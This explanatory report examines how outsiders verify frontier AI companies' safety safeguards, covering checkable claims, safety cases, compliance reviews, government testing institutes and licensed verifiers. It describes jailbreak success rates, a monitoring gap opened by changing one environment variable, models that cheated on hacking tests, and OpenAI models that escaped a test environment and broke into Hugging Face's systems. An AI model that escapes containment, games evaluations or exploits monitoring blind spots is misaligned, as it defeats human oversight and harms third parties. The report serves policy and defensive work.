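# Independent verification of AI safety safeguards: who checks them and what makes companies comply

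## What safeguards are and why their makers' word is not enough

Independent verification of AI safeguards means that people outside an AI company check whether the safeguards it claims to have exist and work. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Verification matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies run most of the tests on their own safeguards, write up the results and decide how much to publish. Governments, business customers and the public then have to judge how far to believe them.

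### The main kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, developers train the model itself to turn down harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. The model may still contain the harmful information, so developers also add filters that screen what the user sends (input filters) and what the model produces (output filters). *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that act while a model is running, reports that Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) on its servers, and that these can cut off a reply partway through.

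Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation, because a user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and send them through several accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports this tactic from both academic research and real cases. To catch this, companies monitor accounts for patterns across users and over time. Access limits are a blunter safeguard that restricts who can use the model at all. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group, under a programme named Project Glasswing.

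Weight security protects the file of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model responds. For example, a company might log every access to the file and let only a handful of engineers copy it. A thief could run the model without the company's filters and monitoring, which stay on its servers, and could also retrain it. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research on models with public weights in which fewer than 100 training examples undid attempts to make a model unlearn dangerous material.

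Release rules bind the company's own decisions. Developers usually set them out in a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangers they test for and the protections they will add if a model crosses a stated level of capability. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such a framework by November 2025. That year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

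Developers stack these measures, hoping that one layer catches what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth. This is reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues also point to research in which attackers got past several layers by designing an attack for each one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, uses "misuse safeguards" in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* to mean only technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a system. A company could do well on a test of those and still have poor weight security or ignore its own release rules.

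### Does it exist, does it work, is it on everywhere?

A statement such as "our models have output filters" can mislead in several ways. The filter may not exist, it may fail as soon as someone tries to get around it, or it may not run on every access route where it is needed. A check therefore has to test for all three problems.

Even the existence of a safeguard needs checking. xAI's safety framework lists safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that set a basic refusal policy, and filters for queries about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, with about a sentence on each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents, gave xAI 19% for its deployment measures and noted that the framework did not tie the prompts and filters to any specific threshold. Companies have also kept earlier voluntary commitments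 unevenly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. This difference may be partly because outsiders have some chance of noticing a missing watermark but can almost never see how a company stores its weights.

How well a safeguard holds up depends on how hard and how often someone tries to get past it. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, developers' own figures show that attackers using prompt injection (inputs crafted to circumvent safeguards) succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, that would be roughly 7% per attempt. A company could then truthfully say that its defences stop about 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 50% chance of getting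 through. Computer Weekly reported that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although finding one now takes longer than it did.

Coverage is easier to overlook. Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, hosts some of Anthropic's models. Its classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material screens the images sent to those models but not their output, according to *Beyond Training*. A customer who knew only that the platform "filters for" such material would misjudge the protection. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found a subtler gap in how Anthropic monitors the AI agents working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single environment variable, a setting stored outside the program, caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic and sharply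 reduced the chance that anyone would monitor it.

Gaps like this can matter more than how well the safeguard works where it runs. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests it checks but runs on only 90% of the traffic. If harmful requests are spread evenly, about 11 in 100 get through, 10 of them in the unfiltered traffic. An attacker would look for the unfiltered route, so in practice more would get through.

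### Verification, evaluation, audit, and who counts as a third party

Brundage and colleagues distinguish several terms that company announcements tend to confuse. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the output filter runs on every request to a given model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing some property, such as how often the filter misses. "Assessment" covers either activity or both. In an audit, which is more formal, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. A tester who finds ten ways round a filter has carried out an evaluation, which could become an audit only if someone defined what counts as passing.

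Who does the checking also matters. In first-party checking, the developer examines itself. In second-party checking, a customer examines the developer, as when a bank tests a model before buying it. A third party is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result.

Not every outside assessor is independent. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems, which gave each company an outside view, but from a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, uses the term "third-party assessment" broadly. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) includes outsiders who confirm a developer's results or test its models by their own methods, but also specialists who supplement the developer's internal team when it lacks expertise or staff. Those specialists can improve the company's tests, but they are still doing the company's work, and someone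 else would have to check it.

### Blind spots and commercial interest

Self-checking falls short even when everyone is honest. People who build a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Close-knit teams are also prone to groupthink, in which members keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the Royal United Services Institute, accepts that developers may have blind spots "despite good intentions", given the pace, scale and commercial pressure of the work.

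There is some direct evidence that outside checks find problems. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring only after getting inside access, and described it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. These are individual cases, so they don't show how much a typical outside check would find.

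The other weakness is the developer's financial interest in the result. It competes on capability, speed and market position, and it decides whether its own system is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, where excessive self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, says in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts: "They kind of write their own rules." Brundage is not neutral, since he now heads an institute that campaigns for audits, but the conflict of interest is clear without his testimony.

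Developers also lose when safeguards fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI acknowledged that this caused great cost and delays to its research. Such losses give developers a real incentive to make safeguards work, but it is strongest when the failure is public and the company itself suffers the harm, and much weaker when the harm falls on strangers or nobody can trace it. Meanwhile, a less careful competitor can make the same safety claims while spending less.

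Blind spots and commercial interest need different remedies. Almost any competent newcomer, including a rival or a paid consultant, can help with a blind spot, but only a checker who won't be harmed by reporting bad results removes the conflict of interest.

Publishing more about safeguards would not be enough to let everyone judge them. Some details ought to stay confidential. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats because attackers could use them, and a full description of a filter would help people evade it. Readers also need expertise to interpret what is published. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge, which may measure the ability to make a biological weapon or may only reflect general microbiology. A minister or an insurer cannot tell which from a score. A published report is also still the company's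 own account. Bengio and colleagues cite a review by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, of 20 organisations' disclosures about AI risk, in which few gave their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

Outside reviewers with access to confidential material can assess what a company leaves out of its published documents. METR, for instance, has reviewed an unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Publication still helps such reviewers because it puts claims on record for them to check.

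### Why developers are cautious about outsiders

Secrecy is the most obvious worry. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work on site may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their task, and could carry what they learn to a competitor. Security is a related worry, because every outsider with a login gives thieves or hostile states another way to steal the model or tamper with it. According to the newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a third-party contractor, on the day the model's limited release began. The post does not suggest that the contractor was a safety evaluator, but an evaluator's credentials could leak in the same way.

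Checks also take time, because the company has to vet the evaluators, issue devices, escort visitors and pull engineers away from other work. Repeating a large set of tests uses computing power too. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and to show that they can protect it before they get it. Developers also worry about what a check might reveal. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems, and a court could similarly order the disclosure of an AI evaluator's notes.

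Specialised safety evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred work full-time worldwide, including perhaps 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour. Kahn adds that the companies they evaluate often lure them away with lucrative offers.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Banking and nuclear power handle secrecy and security with escorts, secured rooms and waiting periods before an inspector may change employers, and there is no obvious reason AI companies could not do the same. Fear of embarrassing findings does not justify refusing checks. Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to bear that risk, because the possibility of bad news makes the checks valuable. They concede that this is unfair while checks remain voluntary, since a developer that lets evaluators in takes on legal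 and reputational risk that a developer that refuses avoids. The shortage of experts looks like the hardest problem to solve quickly, because money alone does not produce experienced evaluators within a year.

### Outside checking at the end of 2025

In December 2025, outside checking was voluntary almost everywhere and concentrated among a few developers. Signing was optional even for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories to independent evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind used them but generally did not name them, while xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release.

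Most evaluators had only black-box access: they could send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as any customer can. They worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and they rarely had more than a few weeks for testing and sometimes had only days. Some providers changed a model in the middle of a test, or switched to a weaker version under heavy load without notice, so evaluators could not always be sure which system they had tested. Nor did they know how long their findings would remain valid. Because evaluators needed the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, they also had a reason to soften their reports on the current one.

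The checks were also narrow in content. Evaluators mostly measured what models could do, and less often whether safeguards held. Specialist groups such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs attacked safeguards, but mostly those of a single system, and they seldom tested whether a company would notice misuse spread over many accounts. Few outsiders confirmed specific claims, partly because companies had made few claims specific enough to confirm. One exception was METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

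AI companies began giving outside evaluators more access within months. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, the first time an evaluator had examined a frontier developer's internal systems from inside the company. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although they could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Illinois has passed a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

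## Turning a safety promise into a claim that can be checked

Even an auditor with full access needs to know what would count as a failure. Suppose a company says, "We have strong safeguards against biological misuse." An auditor could spend months there without finding anything that contradicts this, because "strong" has no agreed meaning and the company hasn't said which misuse it means, by whom, or on which products. Someone has to rewrite the promise to specify these things before anyone can check it.

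A company can start from its existing rules, according to the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. If its usage policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the company can restate this as a requirement that its safeguards prevent them from doing so. The institute also wants the company to state which attackers it has considered and what assumptions it has made. But a promise to stop every user would not help separate good safeguards from bad ones, because no system the institute has tested would meet it.

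### The parts of a checkable claim

A checkable claim specifies the harm, the attacker, the products, their configuration, a threshold, the period covered and the finding that would prove the claim wrong. If any of these is missing, the company can reinterpret the claim after a bad result. "Biological misuse", for example, could mean explaining how anthrax spreads or coaching someone through making and releasing a pathogen.

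A safety claim has to describe the attacker specifically enough for testers to imitate them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A filter that stops this person may barely slow down a trained virologist in a state laboratory. The result also depends on how testers play the attacker. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study showing that the choice of attack strategy can make tests of monitoring systems misleading.

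Companies usually run several systems. They may offer the same model through a chat app, an API (the connection other companies' software uses to reach the model) and a partner's cloud service, each with different filters. The claim should therefore list the products it covers and record the versions of the model, filters and system prompt, so that an auditor can later tell whether the company has changed any of them.

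The threshold sets how much protection is enough, for instance how many days of work an attacker must need. The period matters because a company's claim can become false as attacks improve, even if its product stays the same. In February 2026, for example, AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a single method that makes a model answer most harmful requests in a domain.

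Before testing begins, the company and the auditor should agree on what finding would refute the claim. Otherwise, the company can too easily argue later that the testers were unusually skilled, or that the answers they obtained weren't really dangerous.

### One promise rewritten as five claims

In this example, the company with "strong safeguards" runs a chat app, an API and a copy of its model on a partner's cloud service. Its tests show that the model, without safeguards, could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The claims below concern one harm, a large-scale biological attack, and one attacker, a novice who has less than $30,000 and works for more than two weeks. They cover a named version of the model with the filters and prompts on file on 1 March. They expire after six months, or sooner if the company replaces the model, filters or prompts. The attacker's profile and the one-month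 deadline in the last claim come from Clymer and colleagues, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prolonged help to novices is the only way the model could add seriously to the risk of a biological attack. | Tests of the model without safeguards, which outside biosecurity experts then assess | The model gives trained biologists substantial help, or a handful of answers is enough to cause the harm |
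| 2. Filters screen every request and every reply in the app, the API and the partner's cloud. | Configuration records, logs, and test requests sent by each route | One unscreened route, or one customer with an undisclosed exemption |
| 3. Evading the safeguards for long enough to get useful answers to 60 representative harmful requests takes a novice at least 30 days. | Timed attempts by a red team (testers who attack the system) with at least a novice's skill and money | Any tester succeeds in under 30 days |
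| 4. A banned user needs at least five days to get a working account again. | A separate team's attempts to defeat the identity checks, plus expert estimates for illegal methods that testers can't use | A tester regains access in under five days |
| 5. When tests predict that the risk will cross the agreed limit, the company repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month. | Dated records of earlier warnings and repairs, and practice drills | A month after such a warning, the weakness remains and access is unchanged |

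The testers for the third claim keep their accounts, but the company adds five days to their time whenever it would have banned them. Clymer and colleagues suggest separating the tests this way because constant bans would leave testers less time to look for weaknesses.

All five claims must be true for the promise to hold. If the cloud copy has no filter, attackers will use that copy, and the 30 days in the third claim will mean little. The rewritten promise also makes clear that it doesn't cover trained biologists or people who steal the model's weights. A buyer worried about either needs further claims.

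### Building the claims into a safety case

A safety case combines such claims into one argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard in defining it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The simplest kind is an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for making this argument about hacking. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards keep the risk low enough.

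Clymer and colleagues work through an argument about safeguards. Their top claim is that the assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, T, which could be a number of deaths a year. To get from the days that testers needed to an estimate of harm, they use what they call an uplift model. It estimates yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers. The uplift is R with the protected model minus R with no model.

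Safeguards lower the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a project requires 60 answers and an attacker can use three a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and an attacker who gives up sooner has a lower chance.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI. That gives 10 expected deaths a year. If the unprotected model raised the success rate to 1%, expected deaths would rise to 100 a year. If safeguards held the rate to 0.2%, they would rise only to 20. The protected model would then add 10 expected deaths a year, and the developer would compare that number with T.

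The same model can help set deadlines for repairing safeguards. Using example figures, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need a long time to complete a project, so one month for repairs was short enough. A month would be far too long for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out, and they leave that problem open.

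A reviewer should look most closely at the evidence for each claim. In this example, much of it is expert judgement, and the evidence that the developer will fix problems within a month is the developer's own policy. A policy records what a company intends to do, so the fifth claim above requires dated records of past repairs. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The Frontier Model Forum lists reasoning errors that reviewers find in such arguments, including circular reasoning, selective use of data and the assumption that attackers will overlook simple tricks. It also warns that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system actually in use.

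AISI's principles describe how developers can produce this material. After stating its requirements, a developer lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retesting, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The list includes protections within the system, limits on who can use it, and maintenance to keep both effective. Outsiders can gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. AISI also sees value in developers showing outsiders the final justification and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary.

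An accompanying template from AISI turns the steps into questions for the developer to answer. AISI said it expected to update the principles, but its list of safeguards research included no revised edition as of 23 November 2026. The procedure makes the developer's claim clearer but not necessarily more demanding, because the developer both sets the requirement and decides whether it has met it.

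### Judging a company by its own framework

The most readily available standard for checking a company's safety promises is its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party check whether a company does what its framework promises. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk. By May 2025, Anthropic and the AI company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

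The reviewer can grade each promise as written, or first translate it into controls, specific measures that are either in place or not. For a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named staff who monitor it and a review of likely threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. Homewood and colleagues sketch three versions of the whole exercise:

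| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts from several fields |
| Evidence | High-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
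| Disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key stakeholders | A public summary, with private detailed results for key stakeholders |
| Consequence of failure | No delay to any activity | Some activities wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some activities wait until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

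Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the two less demanding versions for their first review. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version. A company could fail it, announce only that a review had taken place, and release its next model on schedule. The more ambitious of the two would at least give the public a result and the company a reason to act on it.

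Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research in other fields has found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. But they may keep quiet for fear of retaliation or breaching a confidentiality agreement, so Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys and private interviews.

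A more basic objection is that a company judged by its own promises can pass by promising little. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may" seek outside expert input before final decisions, and a reviewer could hardly ever find that Anthropic had broken it. In its first framework, OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative". One test in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and two reasonable reviewers could disagree about what that means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that legislators increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. This gives companies another reason to avoid promises they might break.

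To make safety promises easier to check, Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional wording with if-then commitments, such as a promise to consult outsiders if a test produces a stated result. They also want reviewers to list every promise that was too vague to assess. The list would expose empty promises, but it would not oblige the company to make better ones.

### Industry practice and government standards

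A thin safety framework is easier to spot when compared with competitors' frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies' policies. All the policies in the first edition, from August 2024, used capability thresholds. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, maps five current practices: filtering training data, training the model further to behave safely, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. An auditor could reasonably ask a company that lacks one of these practices to explain why.

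A common practice may still be a poor one. Twelve companies could all monitor their users and miss the same attack. The EU's code of practice therefore calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which "goes beyond best practice" according to the definition METR (2025) quotes in a sample framework. That standard is demanding, but it is hard to audit while best practice is unsettled. An international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) reports. That October, the institute offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it did not seek to impose requirements on developers.

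Outcome standards, which also feature in a draft US federal bill, set the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. A good democratic argument for having governments write them is that most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people who never agreed to the company's idea of acceptable risk. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that the UK had no definitions of acceptable harms or risk thresholds, and argued that a government accountable to Parliament must make these decisions.

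But such standards are hard to write. In the biological example, a government would have to say how many extra expected deaths a year it would accept from one product. Large attacks are too rare for it to check compliance by counting them, so it would need something like the uplift model. Doubling the assumed number of attempts in that model doubles its estimate, and nobody knows the true number. It would be more practical to regulate something testers can measure, such as the days a novice needs to evade the safeguards. But the required number of days would still rest on uncertain estimates, and the rule could miss other routes to harm.

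Governments can also set the wrong scope. A 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026).

The objection to self-chosen promises is therefore correct, but waiting for a reliable outcome standard would leave those promises unchecked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The auditor should report these results separately, because a single "pass" would make a company that kept a demanding promise look the same as one that kept an empty promise. Publishing each claim with all its parts would also let readers see if a company had named no attacker or threshold.

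### When the criterion becomes the target

Once a company knows the criterion, raising its score may be easier than improving its safeguards. Suppose a filter must block 95 of 100 harmful requests on a published list. Engineers could train the filter on that list until it blocks all 100, yet it might still miss the same requests in different words. This can happen without bad faith, because a team with a deadline will work on the requests it expects the auditor to send.

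The timing of a review can also distort its results. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which staff follow the rules more carefully around an expected review. A company that chooses the review date can also wait until its records look good. Models can distort results too, by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities.

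Keeping the test material secret stops a company from simply fitting its safeguards to the test requests. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test and gives the company less chance to spot a mistake in it. Auditors could reduce these problems by publishing test requests once they have stopped using them.

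Clymer and colleagues would also let the developer use the testers' requests for routine repairs but not for other training, so that the safeguards don't become specialised against one team's methods. They would pay testers well for getting past the safeguards and bar them from holding shares in the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and want findings to lapse when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. Tying reviews to new releases can make use of the extra care staff take while under review, because that care then comes when the risk is highest.

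The auditor can still tell the company what the standard is and give notice before changing it, and it would be unfair not to. In the biological example, the company should know in advance that a novice must need at least 30 days, but not which 60 requests the testers will send.

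## Who does the checking

If a company promises that its safeguards will delay a novice for 30 days, someone has to test that by trying to get past them as a novice would. The company can invite an outside assessor, a government institute can run the test, or a government can license private firms to run it. Researchers with no connection to the company can also test whatever it sells to the public. These checkers differ in what they can see and in how freely they can report a failure.

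### Assessors the company invites

An invited assessor can start quickly and see a great deal because the company has already agreed to let it in. METR and Redwood Research were investigating inside OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. No public body was responsible for such an investigation, and Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered the break-in or required OpenAI to disclose it.

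But these checks happen only if the company invites them. The company picks the assessor and agrees the scope, and a company with poor safeguards can invite nobody. METR's inquiry also relied on OpenAI for its tools. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR got anything wrong, but if that family of models tends to miss something, the investigators' tool may have missed it too.

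### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can ask intelligence agencies what real attackers are trying to do. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how each institute tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic used the weaknesses they found to strengthen the filters. Testing several versions also let the institutes check repairs.

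Testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went less well. AISI rated it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. OpenAI released it to the public in spring 2026 and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous hacking requests from users it had not vetted. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not test that version properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

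The criticism is fair, although "broken" is too strong a word for the test itself, because AISI found a serious vulnerability and OpenAI responded to it. But AISI couldn't confirm the fix, and OpenAI had no duty to wait until it could. Transformer also accepts that the updated safeguards may be robust and that account monitoring adds some protection. Requiring developers to hold a model back until the original tester has checked the fix would address much of the problem, but neither institute has the power to impose such a rule.

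The US government expanded its testing that summer but kept it voluntary. Through a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, it sought access to AI models before release to assess them. In early August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks*. Agreed tests improve on deals that each company negotiates separately, but a developer can decline them, and a hacking test reveals little about safeguards against biological weapons.

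The European Union has more legal power. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to risks, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

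Governments can also have an interest in the result. In spring 2026 the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, had reportedly planned to appoint a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher as CAISI's director, then changed its mind during the hiring process. Under these conditions, a developer could reasonably fear a hostile finding, and the public could fear that the government would be lenient with a favoured supplier. Publishing the test methods and results would help address both concerns.

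### Private verifiers with a government licence

Fathom, an advocacy group that Freedman leads, has spent two years developing a third arrangement. Under the plan in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve and licenses competing private firms to check whether the systems achieve them. Fathom calls these firms independent verification organisations (IVOs). Companies that take part earn a sign of trustworthiness and a clearer legal position. Fathom would make participation compulsory for catastrophic risks and leave it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

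Private firms can often pay specialists more than a government can, and the state can discipline the firms through their licences. Company auditing already works roughly like this. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result, as evidence that auditors stake their reputation on their work. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and the firm was punished only after investors had lost their money. Punishing a careless verifier after a biological attack would be even less useful.

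Licensed verification of frontier models has no track record yet, but three states have taken steps towards it. Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The law creates a verification pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and approved experts check whether products meet them. Tech Jack Solutions' *Connecticut Passes First US Law Requiring Independent AI Model Verification* reports that the state can approve at most five verifiers. Contrary to that title, Fathom describes the pilot as voluntary. The law's provisions take effect in stages from October 2026 to January 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

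California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and must have procedures for suspending IVOs that fall short. No developer has to hire an IVO or pass an audit before releasing a model.

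An earlier version of SB 813 gave companies more reason to volunteer for checks. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its AI model. The final law treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This removes much of the legal reward in Fathom's model, so a developer with weak safeguards now has little to gain by asking for a check.

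A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors more strictly than SB 813 regulates developers. It requires a state registry by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from doing "covered" AI audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because California would be setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

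Virginia has so far ordered only a study. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license verifiers, and Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

### Outside researchers

Researchers outside the company can test a public product without asking permission. They can also compare rival products, a test that a company is unlikely to commission if it might come last. Transformer describes a study in which researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs. Grok and Gemini were more likely than ChatGPT and Claude to encourage them.

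The study did not include the newest models, a common problem for researchers who get access only when the public does. These researchers also can't inspect filter settings or logs, so they may find that a safeguard failed without learning why.

Legal risk is a further obstacle. Someone who tries to defeat a safeguard may breach the company's terms of use, and the company can close their account. In the United States it might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a study of whether a chatbot encourages delusions may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

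In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Some companies already offer narrower protection through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. OpenAI, for example, launched one for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards. But the company decides what its bounty covers, so researchers who study unwelcome topics still need legal protection.

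That protection would need limits, because a researcher asking for pathogen instructions looks like an attacker, and a law that shielded anyone who claimed to be doing research would shield attackers too. Researchers could register their test accounts with an independent body before they start. The company would not know which accounts belonged to testers, but a researcher it later accused could prove what the account was for.

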